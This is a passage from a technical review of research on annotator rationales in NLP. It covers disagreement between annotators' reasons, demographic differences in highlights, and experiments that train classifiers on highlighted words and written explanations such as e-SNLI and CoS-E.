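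The gap between 13% and 61% comes partly from how the two teams counted. *LiTEx* can put nearly identical reasons into different categories. To explain why a person with a pile of coconuts is near it, one worker wrote that "with" implies "near", and another wrote that if the person is with the coconuts, they are near them. *LiTEx* classifies the first reason as semantic and the second as inferential knowledge. Some differences are also classification errors. One annotator classified all the explanations in the main study, and a second annotator chose the same category 89% of the time in the sample of 201. The true rate of different reasons in e-SNLI is therefore probably lower than 61%.

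A follow-up, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applied the categories to two datasets whose annotators had chosen their own labels. Individual annotators clearly preferred certain categories. Among four workers who had labelled the same 115 items for Jiang and colleagues, one used inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. When all four chose the same label, 38% of the pairs of explanations still differed in category, not much less than the 46% when their labels were as divided as possible. In the *VariErr NLI* data, the corresponding figures were 24% and 50%.

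Hong and colleagues also found that people who gave the same kind of reason tended to agree on the label more than people who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. Some of this follows from how the categories are defined, since the reason "the premise does not mention it" nearly always goes with the label "neither". In one of the exceptions, a text did not say whether an author's hunches were realistic, and one worker answered "neither" for that reason while another answered "false" for much the same reason. They probably understood the answer options differently, which comparing their labels alone could not have shown.

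A person's reason can also change while the label stays the same. Riedler and colleagues had the same five annotators judge each hypothesis twice, first against a written caption and then against the photograph it described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Among the pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to classify, annotators kept their reason in 234 and changed it in 157, or about 40%. Training a model on photographs with explanations written for captions would therefore often give it reasons that annotators wouldn't use for the photographs, even when they would choose the same label.

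Some of these differences don't appear in highlights. In *LiTEx*, two workers highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to show that the sentences conflict. One thought that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other thought that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Because their highlights are identical, a model would get two different reasons only if it were trained on their written explanations.

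Different reasons may still account for some of the disagreement between highlights. When the researchers gave two annotators someone else's explanation and had them mark the words that supported it, the two annotators' highlights overlapped closely with each other (IoU of 0.89) but less with the original workers' highlights (0.66 and 0.71). Even people who know a worker's reason don't mark exactly the same words as the worker, so differences in marking habits remain.

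The kind of reason also affects how much text workers highlight. Explanations that relied on world knowledge came with short highlights, and syntactic explanations came with the longest. A worker who marks few words may therefore be relying on knowledge that isn't in the text, rather than misreading the instructions.

### Differences between demographic groups

Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether rationales differ between demographic groups. They recruited 929 workers on Prolific and kept 744, divided into six groups by ethnicity (Black, Latino or white, in Prolific's broad categories) and age (under 36 or over 37). Most of those excluded gave an ethnicity in the study's survey that did not match their Prolific profile. Many had registered as Latino but described themselves as white, so the groups are more clearly separated by ethnicity than the population is.

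The workers produced 7,458 annotations of film-review excerpts, customer reviews and commonsense questions. The researchers compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label, which for customer reviews left 209 of 480 items. This separates differences in reasons from differences in labels, but it leaves out the items on which the groups disagreed most.

White annotators' highlights overlapped most with those of the other groups on average, and young Black annotators' overlapped least. Young Black annotators' overlap was lower in film and customer reviews but not in the commonsense questions. They marked fewer words than any other group in film reviews (25.1%), which may have lowered their overlap there. In customer reviews they marked 32.5%, slightly more than average, so the number of words they marked does not explain their low overlap there.

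The study's main limitation is that only one person from each group marked each item, so every comparison between groups on an item is a comparison between two individuals. No two young Black annotators marked the same review, for example, so we can't tell whether they agree with one another more than with anyone else. Each person marked about ten items, and each group had only 26 people for film reviews, so a few people with unusual habits could shift a group's result. With two people per group on every item, researchers could compare disagreement within groups with disagreement between them.

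Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the highlights with attributions from 16 BERT-type language models. They report that the models generally matched older or white annotators best. In the two review datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones in every ethnic group, except that on film reviews they matched younger white annotators better than older white annotators. The groups hardly differed on commonsense questions.

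Highlight length could produce much of this pattern. For each group, the researchers took as many of a model's top words as that group marked on average, and scored the overlap with token F1. Two people who each mark 30% of the words at random get a token F1 of about 0.30, compared with about 0.25 if they each mark 25%, so groups that mark more words score higher by chance. Older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every comparison where the models matched the older group better. Among white annotators of film reviews, the younger ones marked more (32.7% against 29.1%). On commonsense questions, all six groups marked between 31.9% and 34.1%.

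The gap between groups is also small. With one of the two attribution methods, the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on average, and the models' average token F1 was 0.29, about what random marking would score. Some models did better. Eberle and colleagues later combined the same film-review highlights by majority vote and found a kappa of 0.46 with RoBERTa's attributions. Measuring each group's match with kappa, which corrects for chance, would show whether models' attributions match some groups' reasons better than others' once length is taken into account.

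### A model of each annotator

If individuals have stable ways of reasoning, a model might learn each person's separately. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun tried this with the four annotators from *VariErr NLI*, using 388 items for training and 50 for testing. A classifier predicted each annotator's labels from the two sentences, a learned representation of the annotator, and facts such as the annotator's age and education. A second model then wrote an explanation on that annotator's behalf.

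They tried two ways of connecting the models. One put the classifier's predicted probabilities into the second model's prompt as text, and the other gave the second model the classifier's internal representation of the sentences and the annotator. The two versions scored 92.3 and 93.9 on macro F1, a measure of label accuracy, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations. The similarity in meaning between the generated explanations and the annotators' own was 51.0 and 53.4 out of 100.

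Sarumi and colleagues' design does not support their conclusion that modelling explanations greatly improves the predictions. The text-based version has no connection through which learning to explain could change the classifier, and in the other version they froze the classifier before training the explainer, so something else must account for the higher scores. The prompts for the text-based explainer also contained the annotator's correct labels during training.

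The explanation scores do not show that the model learned individual reasoning either, because a generic explanation could be fairly similar to everyone's. A stronger test would check whether the explanation generated for one annotator is closer to that person's own explanation than to those of the other three. The researchers warn against generalising from four people and a small test set. Three of the four were Chinese master's students and the other was a German postdoc, so the study can't separate the effects of nationality, education and personal habit.

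### Whose reasons should a model follow?

A developer can train a model on one agreed specification, a separate one for each group or person, or a distribution of everyone's reasons.

A single specification is easiest to state, publish and test. It is also more achievable than the disagreements suggest if its main purpose is to exclude spurious cues. One reader may care about the story and another about the acting, but neither would cite an exclamation mark as a reason to think a film is good. A mask that includes every sensible reason would keep both readers' evidence and still leave out the punctuation. Kamp and colleagues make a related argument for keeping disputed words in hate-speech rationales, because a single annotator may mark too strictly.

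The drawback is that someone has to decide which reasons are sensible, and a majority vote automatically excludes reasons that only a minority holds. With one annotator from each of six groups, a word that matters to only one group gets one vote in six, so it would be dropped.

Separate specifications avoid this. Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a model can be equally accurate for every group but rely on reasons that only some groups recognise, which could make it less reliable for the others. The argument for modelling individuals is that each person's reasons can be coherent alone but not when combined with other people's. For example, the worker who thought the speaker must love summer and the worker who noticed the wrong season made different assumptions about the same sentence, so combining their highlights would represent neither worker's reasoning.

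But a separate specification for each person requires far more data from each of them. The *VariErr NLI* annotators each spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items, while Jakobsen and colleagues' workers marked about ten items each. A specification for each group requires less data per person, but it may suit many of the group's members badly, and the mismatched survey answers show how hard it can be to decide who belongs to which group.

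Muscato and colleagues favour distributions for subjective tasks such as hate speech, where they see no single correct explanation. A distribution keeps a minority's evidence without giving it the same weight as everyone else's, and it lets a model's output reflect uncertainty where people disagree. But a distribution requires several annotators per item. If 20% of people would mark a word, the chance that no annotator marks it is 51% with three annotators and 11% with ten. With ten annotators per item instead of three, the same budget covers less than a third as many items.

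A distribution also depends on who the researchers recruit. Hong and colleagues give the example of the item about the author's hunches, which appeared in two datasets. Three of four annotators in one dataset called the hypothesis false, while three of four in the other answered "neither". A model trained on either distribution would learn the views of that particular set of annotators, so the developer still has to decide whose reasons count when choosing whom to recruit.

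A pilot study could help a developer decide whether to combine annotators' rationales into one specification. Chew and colleagues propose having annotators judge one another's labels and explanations, then measuring whether approval depends mainly on the item or on who is judging whom. If some items divide everyone and the annotators otherwise behave alike, one specification is reasonable. If the same people keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting everyone else's, combining all the rationales would hide a real division between groups.

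## Training experiments with highlighted text

After choosing whose highlights to use, researchers still have to decide how a training program should use them. The methods researchers have tried since 2007 require different things of the model, and several let it keep relying on an exclamation mark.

### Deleting the evidence from film reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers, an expert rather than a crowd, read 1,800 of them and highlighted passages that supported the known label, about 8.5 per review. Annotators were instructed to mark enough passages to make a convincing case but not to go out of their way to mark everything, so the highlights were not comprehensive.

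The classifier was a support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means "positive". For each highlighted passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example, a copy of the review without that passage. They then required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \geq \mu$$

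Here $x$ is the review, $v$ is the copy, $w$ is the list of word weights, $y$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $\mu$ is the required difference. Training allowed violations of this rule but penalized them, since some highlights are mistakes.

Everything the review and its copy have in common cancels out. If the deleted passage is "the acting is superb", the rule only requires the weights of those four words to add up to at least $\mu$ (apart from an adjustment for the length of the review). This is the "use these words" reading of a highlight. The exclamation mark is in both versions, so the rule doesn't limit its weight. In the review that contains "great" twice, deleting one "great" doesn't change that word's contribution, because this classifier records only whether a word occurs.

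Accuracy on 200 test reviews rose at both of these training sizes:

| Training reviews | No highlights | Half the reviews highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain came from the first half of the highlights. The classifier also needed the unmarked text. It did worse when Zaidan and colleagues trained it on the highlighted passages alone than when they trained it on reviews with those passages removed.

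They also timed four people, two of the researchers and two paid students. Three of them took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight reviews as to label them alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 labelled ones and give slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%, a difference of less than two test reviews). Highlighting only half of the 800 gives almost the same accuracy in three quarters of the time. The fourth annotator would probably have used the time better by labelling more reviews without highlighting.

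### Adding a penalty to the loss

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when its predictions are poor. Rationale supervision adds a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ measures the error in the predicted label, $L_{\text{rationale}}$ measures how far the model's attribution scores are from the human highlight, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

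Suppose the review is "Simply superb acting!" and a worker marks "superb acting". The mask is 0 1 1 0. Attention weights add up to 1, so the program divides the mask by the number of marked words to get a target of (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). If the model's attention is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), with the most on the exclamation mark, the mean absolute error is

$$L_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{|0.1-0| + |0.2-0.5| + |0.3-0.5| + |0.4-0|}{4} = \frac{1.0}{4} = 0.25.$$

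If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the usual label loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With $\lambda$ = 1, the total loss is about 0.355, and training adjusts the network to lower it.

Mean absolute error is only one way to measure the distance. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six, and *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added one that counts only the attention on unmarked words. The table shows five of these measures for the attention above and for a second pattern, (0.02, 0.85, 0.11, 0.02), in which the model puts most of its attention on "superb" and almost none on the exclamation mark.

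| Measure | What it penalises | Most attention on "!" | Most attention on "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Any difference from the target | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Mean squared error | Mainly large differences | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| KL divergence, per word | Too little attention to marked words | 0.178 | 0.123 |
| Attention mass | Attention to unmarked words | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Order loss | An unmarked word that outranks a marked one | 0.313 | 0 |

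Mean squared error hardly distinguishes the two patterns, because it also penalises the model for preferring "superb" to "acting". Attention mass and order loss fall to almost nothing once the exclamation mark no longer influences attention. They are more suitable if the developer wants to exclude spurious cues and the worker never said that both marked words matter equally.

The value of $\lambda$ can matter as much as the measure. If 50 words of a 500-word review are marked, a model that spreads its attention evenly has a mean squared error of only 0.000036, which at $\lambda$ = 1 would have almost no effect beside a label loss of 0.1. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best value varied greatly with the measure and the amount of training data. Several earlier teams, however, had left it at 1.

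Researchers also have to choose which attention weights to supervise, because BERT has a separate set for each attention head. Most use the weights from the special token that summarises the text for classification. Some teams supervise every head, and others only the last layer. On hate speech, Eilertsen and colleagues found little difference between heads, or between layers 6 and 11. They switch the penalty off for posts that are labelled normal or have no highlight, to avoid training the model on an empty mask.

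Joshi and colleagues also tried penalizing gradients. They estimated each word's effect on the output by multiplying its gradient by the numbers that represent the word. Gradients reflect this effect more directly than attention weights do, but training on them takes more computation because it requires calculating how the gradients change as the network changes.

### Predicting the label and the highlight together

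In joint prediction, the model learns to predict both the label and which words a person would mark. Researchers hope that learning to find the evidence will also improve classification. But a network with enough capacity could learn the two tasks separately, and accurate highlights would then show little about how it chose the label.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, designed their model to prevent this. The part that predicted the marks could use general habits, such as the typical length of an annotator's phrases, but it had access to the words themselves only through the classifier's weights. If an annotator often marked "great", the model could account for that only by increasing the weight of "great" in the classifier.

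They tested it separately on the highlights of four annotators.

| Annotator | 20 training reviews, labels only | 20 reviews with highlights | 100 training reviews, labels only | 100 reviews with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 71% | 76% |
| A3 | 62.2% | 63.6% | 73% | 76% |
| A4 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 71% | 77% |
| A5 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 70% | 74% |

The gains appeared for every annotator, although their marking styles differed. Accuracy was usually highest when the program had learned the style of the person whose highlights it was using.

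Joint training needs to give highlights less weight because they greatly outnumber the labels. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words that an annotator either marked or left unmarked. When Zaidan and Eisner didn't scale down the highlight term in the training objective, the model predicted highlights better and labels noticeably worse. They got good results by multiplying that term by a number between 1/300 and 1/50.

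Later networks use the highlights they predict to classify the text. RA-CNN, one of the baselines in the MARTA experiments, weights each sentence by its estimated probability of being a rationale. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained RA-CNN on the film reviews from 2007 in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*. It classified 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly, compared with 88.5% for a similar network that learned its sentence weights without highlights. The difference is three reviews, and each figure is the best of several runs.

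Strout and colleagues found a clearer difference in plausibility. Among reviews that both networks classified correctly, crowd workers thought RA-CNN's top three sentences supported the label better in 43%, preferred the other network's in 20%, and rated the rest equal. On a few reviews that both networks got wrong, RA-CNN tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong answer, while the other network picked more that supported the right one. Convincing highlights could therefore make an error harder to notice.

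*Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral values in text, describes a newer design. A component first learns to predict human highlights, and the classifier then mixes the predicted highlight with its own attention:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{rat}}$$

If the classifier's own attention to "superb" is 0.2, the predicted highlight gives it 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the combined attention is 0.35. The model learns $\alpha$ during training, so it can rely less on poor highlights. But it could also learn to rely less on good ones if a spurious cue predicts the training labels better.

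### Extracting words first and classifying from them alone

A stricter design splits the model into an extractor, which selects words, and a predictor, which sees only those words. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed it in 2016 for training without human highlights, using a penalty on the number of words selected. Carton and colleagues built both parts from BERT and, in one version, replaced that penalty with one for differing from the human highlights.

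If the extractor leaves out the exclamation mark, the predictor has no access to it, whereas moving attention away from the exclamation mark doesn't guarantee this. However, the extractor and predictor train together, so the extractor can pass on information through its choice of words. For example, it might select a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one, and the predictor could infer the label from the punctuation. The extractor also sometimes collapses and selects everything or nothing. Carton and colleagues found that training the predictor on full texts first seemed to reduce this problem.

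Each cell below gives label accuracy and, where the model selects words, the token F1 of its selection against the human marks.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Extractor without human marks | Extractor trained on human marks | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% (F1 0.22) | 67.0% (F1 0.47) | 71.2% (F1 0.57) |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% (F1 0.23) | 90.7% (F1 0.68) | 91.5% (F1 0.81) |
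| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% (F1 0.41) | 87.8% (F1 0.59) | 90.1% (F1 0.60) |

On MultiRC, training with human marks more than doubled the F1 of the extractor's selections without improving its answers. On e-SNLI, the selections also matched the human marks more closely, but accuracy fell by about a point.

### Why a closer match need not raise accuracy

Carton and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an ordinary rationale loss penalizes missed words and extra words equally, although missed words did much more harm to plain BERT on MultiRC. Second, BERT needed more than 90% of the marked words on FEVER and e-SNLI to match its full-text performance, so even a fairly accurate extractor could omit something essential.

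Human highlights also vary in how useful they are to a model. On MultiRC, BERT answered incorrectly for 26% of the highlights when given only the highlighted text. In about a quarter of those cases, it would have answered correctly from the full text. In FEVER, one highlight for the false claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. omits the best evidence against it, a statement that the company belongs to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group. An extractor that copied this highlight perfectly would remove that evidence.

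They tried four changes. One gives marked words a larger weight in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 + w\,m_i)\, \text{CE}(m_i, \hat{m}_i)$$

$N$ is the number of words, $m_i$ is 1 if a person marked word $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{m}_i$ is the extractor's estimated probability of a mark, and CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for such predictions. With $w$ = 4, each marked word counts five times as much as an unmarked one. If people would mark a certain kind of word 20% of the time, the estimate that minimises the loss is no longer 0.2 but

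$$\frac{5 \times 0.2}{5 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 0.56.$$

The extractor would now select such a word, along with any other word that people would mark more than a sixth of the time.

Another change makes the extractor select or reject whole sentences, so it can't drop a word from the middle of the evidence. A third shows the predictor the full text, with each word tagged as selected or not selected by the extractor. The last ignores any human highlight that leads the predictor to the wrong answer.

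The best model on MultiRC combined the first three and beat plain BERT by about 3 points. The gain was 1.3 points on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where it was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues chose the best of 72 versions for each of the first two datasets and 36 for e-SNLI, which tends to exaggerate gains. Their regression over all the versions is less vulnerable to this. It estimates how many points of accuracy each change added or removed:

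| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger weight on marked words | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Whole sentences | +1.5 | +0.1 (not significant) | not tried |
| Tags instead of removal | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Ignoring unhelpful highlights | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Ignoring unhelpful highlights may have failed because it left too little training data. It lowered agreement with the human highlights, even with those still used in training.

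Accuracy was also only loosely tied to matching human marks in individual models. The best MultiRC model without whole-sentence selection matched the marks with an F1 of only 0.42, lower than the ordinary supervised extractor, but answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with the extractor's 67.0%. On e-SNLI, the best model that removed unselected words reached 89.9% accuracy by selecting every word, which made it little different from plain BERT.

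All three of the best models used tags, so their predictors saw the whole text and could still use an exclamation mark that the extractor had marked as unimportant. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this design only weakly guarantees that the predictor uses the selected words. On MultiRC and FEVER, the best models that removed unselected words were only 0.2 and 0.1 points less accurate, so most of the gain there was possible without tags.

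### Four models on fourteen tasks

A gain on one dataset may depend on the model or the task, so Kamp and colleagues tested one simple method, an attention penalty, on several of each. They used four small language models of between 110 and 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and trained each three times on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets. They report the F1 score with the penalty divided by the score without it, so 1.05 means a relative gain of 5%.

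| Model | Tasks with an average gain | Gains whose confidence interval lay above 1 | Arguments, same topics | Arguments, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Of the 56 combinations, 10 showed a consistent gain and six showed a consistent loss, with the whole confidence interval below 1. Kamp and colleagues warn that three runs are too few for reliable intervals, but the results don't support a general benefit.

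The last two columns come from a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. BERT's F1 was 0.81 when the training and test sentences covered the same topics, and 0.69 when the test topics were new. The penalty raised the score on new topics by 14%, to about 0.79, which closed most of the gap. Without the penalty, a model can learn that words about wages indicate an argument, which is useless for other topics. But none of the other three models gained on new topics, so the change of topic can't be the whole explanation.

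ModernBERT had the largest relative gain in the study, 22% on HateXplain with the union of workers' highlights. But its F1 started at only 0.50 and rose to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without any penalty. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings, and a better-tuned ModernBERT might have had less room to improve.

Much of this evidence also comes from marks that people didn't make to explain a label. Ten of the 14 task versions reuse labels from other tasks. In one, the model decides whether a sentence names a person, and the "rationale" is the name. For SST, a program converted sentiment ratings of individual phrases into masks. Only HateXplain and e-SNLI have highlights from people who were asked to justify a label. They produced three consistent gains, all on HateXplain, and two consistent losses, both on e-SNLI.

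### Why sufficiency did not predict which highlights help

The sufficiency score did not clearly predict which datasets would gain most from highlights. Kamp and colleagues had expected it to, because a low score means that a model is about as confident from the marked words alone as from the whole text, which suggests that the highlight contains everything the model needs. For BERT, datasets with lower scores tended to gain more (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

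The same score can describe very different situations. These figures are invented:

| Situation | Correct label, full text | Correct label, marked words only | Sufficiency | Scope for the highlight to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model already answers correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Little |
| Neither version gives it the answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Unclear |
| The unmarked words mislead it | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 | Large |
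| It needs the unmarked words | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Little, and some risk of harm |

The two examples with a score of 0 have only that score in common. A fully sufficient highlight can still teach the model nothing if the model already uses the highlighted words.

The score is also tied arithmetically to whether the model's prediction is correct. With two possible labels, it can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, so the prediction must be correct. A score below −0.5 likewise requires a wrong prediction. Kamp and colleagues observed the same thresholds for BERT on arguments about new topics. Their finding that high scores go with correct predictions therefore follows partly from the formula.

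The pattern was strongest where training on the marks had worked best. On the arguments about new topics, the retrained BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher for items in the top tenth of scores than for those in the bottom tenth. On the task where BERT gained least, the difference was 15 points.

A different comparison correctly ranked three datasets by their eventual gains from training. Carton and colleagues compared plain BERT's accuracy on the marked words alone with its accuracy on the full text. Accuracy on the marked words was 5.8 points higher on MultiRC, 0.8 lower on FEVER and 15.8 lower on e-SNLI, and the gains from training were 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Unlike sufficiency, this comparison shows whether highlights correct the model's mistakes. Three datasets are too few to establish it as a reliable guide, but it requires only one trained model and a set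 of highlights.

### Small training sets and changes of domain

Highlights seem most likely to help when there are few labels. Zaidan and Eisner's gains of 3 to 6 points came from 100 reviews, and Herrewijnen and colleagues found the largest improvements with 100 or 200 training examples. In the latter study, however, random words often helped about as much as human highlights. Jayaram and Allaway (2021), in *Human Rationales as Attribution Priors for Explainable Stance Detection*, had crowd workers highlight a small part of a small training set. They report that their classifier's reasoning improved, especially on sarcasm, but claim only that its predictions were no worse.

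Highlights can also help more when there are more labels. In the 2007 experiment, the gain from highlights grew from 2.4 points with 800 reviews to 3.7 with 1,600, as the number of highlights also doubled.

The best evidence for a benefit in new domains comes from Joshi and colleagues. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT for long texts, on short film-review excerpts and tested it on other kinds of reviews, including the long film reviews from 2007.

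| Penalty | Short film reviews (training source) | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Gradients, mean absolute error | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradients, order loss | 94.4% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Attention, mean squared error | 94.7% | 91.9% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 96.7% |

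The differences on the training source are negligible, so an ordinary test would not have shown either the benefits or the harm. Across three runs, accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points without a penalty and about 1 point with either attention penalty, so part of the gain came from avoiding bad runs.

The best measure also depended on the task. Order loss was the worst of these measures on the new kinds of reviews but the best when Joshi and colleagues trained on e-SNLI and tested on sentence pairs from other sources, where it raised F1 from 46 to 55. That baseline was weak, scoring only 76 on e-SNLI itself, while Carton and colleagues' plain BERT was right on about 90% of the pairs. A better-trained model might have gained less.

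The gains in these experiments may not have depended much on people marking each text. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual highlights with a general list of positive and negative words, accuracy on the new kinds of reviews was as good or slightly better. The word list did worse on harder tests, such as reviews edited slightly to reverse their meaning. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) also found that machine-generated highlights helped as much as human ones. Sentiment may be a special case, since a program can find words such as "superb" without analyzing the review closely.

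Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the number of highlights. On long film reviews, it was 89.8% with no highlights, 92.4% when a random 5% of the training excerpts had them, 89.8% when 50% did, and 95.5% when all did. Adding highlights should not remove the benefit and then restore it, so differences of a few points in these experiments may be noise.

Joshi and colleagues also compared highlighting with extra labelling for the same annotation time. On Mechanical Turk, labelling and highlighting an item took 1.9 times as long as labelling alone, while highlighting an item that already had a label took 0.8 times as long. They estimate that, starting from 1,000 labelled excerpts, half an hour of highlighting (about 50 highlights at their rates) improved accuracy on other kinds of reviews about as much as 24 more hours of labelling (more than 1,800 labels). The advantage of highlighting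 existing items soon levelled off, and with more time it was better to label and highlight new ones. They took only the timings from the crowd workers. The highlights they used for training were the converted phrase ratings in SST.

Extra labelled texts can sometimes provide the same guidance as highlights. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), networks learned to identify where a cancer had started. Their attention overlapped most with the highlights when they trained on both medical reports and highlights. Training on additional reports instead of highlights produced a similar overlap for words but not for phrases. Training on highlights alone produced the lowest overlap.

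The benefit in new domains is inconsistent across studies. It appeared for BigBird on reviews and for BERT on arguments, but not for the other three models that Kamp and colleagues trained. They also cite *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) as evidence that guiding a model with highlights does not necessarily improve out-of-domain results. BigBird and the models used by Carton and colleagues and by Kamp and colleagues are also tiny by current standards. Larger models start with much more knowledge of language and may have less to gain from learning that "superb" is evidence of a good review, but these experiments don't show whether highlights would still help stop them from using a spurious cue.

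## Experiments with written explanations

A better training method can't recover information that a highlight leaves out. Suppose the premise is that a woman is on a mountain and the hypothesis is that a person is outdoors. A worker can mark "woman", "mountain", "person" and "outdoors". But Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) point out in *e-SNLI* that these marks don't show which words go together, or that every woman is a person but not every person is a woman. The worker can state the relation in a sentence.

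Written explanations can also supply missing facts, as in the example of the race track and the yard. They can state general rules too, even about words that are absent. In one example from *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018), an annotator looking for married couples in the news rejected a pair because the sentence contained none of the words "married", "spouse", "husband" or "wife". Someone labelling film reviews could write that punctuation is irrelevant. With highlights, the same person could only leave the punctuation unmarked, and a reader couldn't tell whether that was deliberate or an oversight.

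But since a sentence can't be turned directly into a mask, a training program needs another way to use it.

### Two designs for e-SNLI

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither. Camburu and colleagues collected them from 6,325 workers on Mechanical Turk, with one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. Workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation. The rules differed by label:

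| Label | Words to highlight | What a correct explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| True | At least one in the premise | Everything in the hypothesis that was not already in the premise |
| False | At least one in each sentence | At least one reason |
| Neither | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one reason |

The explanation had to include at least half of the highlighted words, along with some others, because it was meant to connect the highlighted ones. For a premise about an adult holding a stick and a hypothesis about an adult walking away empty-handed, one worker wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

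Some workers only filled in a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues found such formulas in 11% of the data and had workers explain those pairs again. They then graded a sample of 1,000 explanations. The error rate was 19.6% for true hypotheses, 9.4% for false ones and 7.3% for those labelled "neither". Workers often justified only one part of a true hypothesis.

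SNLI is a useful test because its labels correlate with well-known spurious cues. "Sleeping" and "nobody", for example, appear mostly in false hypotheses, and a network that sees only the hypothesis can label 67% of the pairs correctly. When Camburu and colleagues trained such a network, it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. A similar network that wrote explanations from the hypothesis alone produced correct ones for only about 7 of the 100. A model that has to explain its answers might therefore need more than these cues.

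They tried two designs, using recurrent networks, which predate BERT. In the first, one network predicts the label and then writes an explanation for it. In the second, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

| Design | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
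| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 50% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64% |

In the first design, learning to explain made no difference to label accuracy. It also made almost no difference on two other collections of sentence pairs (53.5% against 53.3%, and 57.2% against 57.0%). This design, like joint prediction of labels and highlights, does not make the label depend on the explanation.

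In the second design, one network writes an explanation and another predicts the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues argue that this gives more reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. But the wording of an explanation can reveal the label even when its reasoning is wrong. A classifier that saw only the human explanations identified 96.8% of the labels. The first network could therefore respond to "sleeping" with a sentence worded like an explanation of a contradiction, and the second would still recover the label "false". This could help explain why the best version labelled 82% of pairs correctly although only 64% of its explanations were correct.

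### Uninformative explanations in CoS-E

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E in a similar way for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a question, its possible answers and the correct one. They highlighted words in the question and wrote why the correct answer was the most appropriate. Automatic checks rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or were copied from the question or the answers. Only one worker explained each question.

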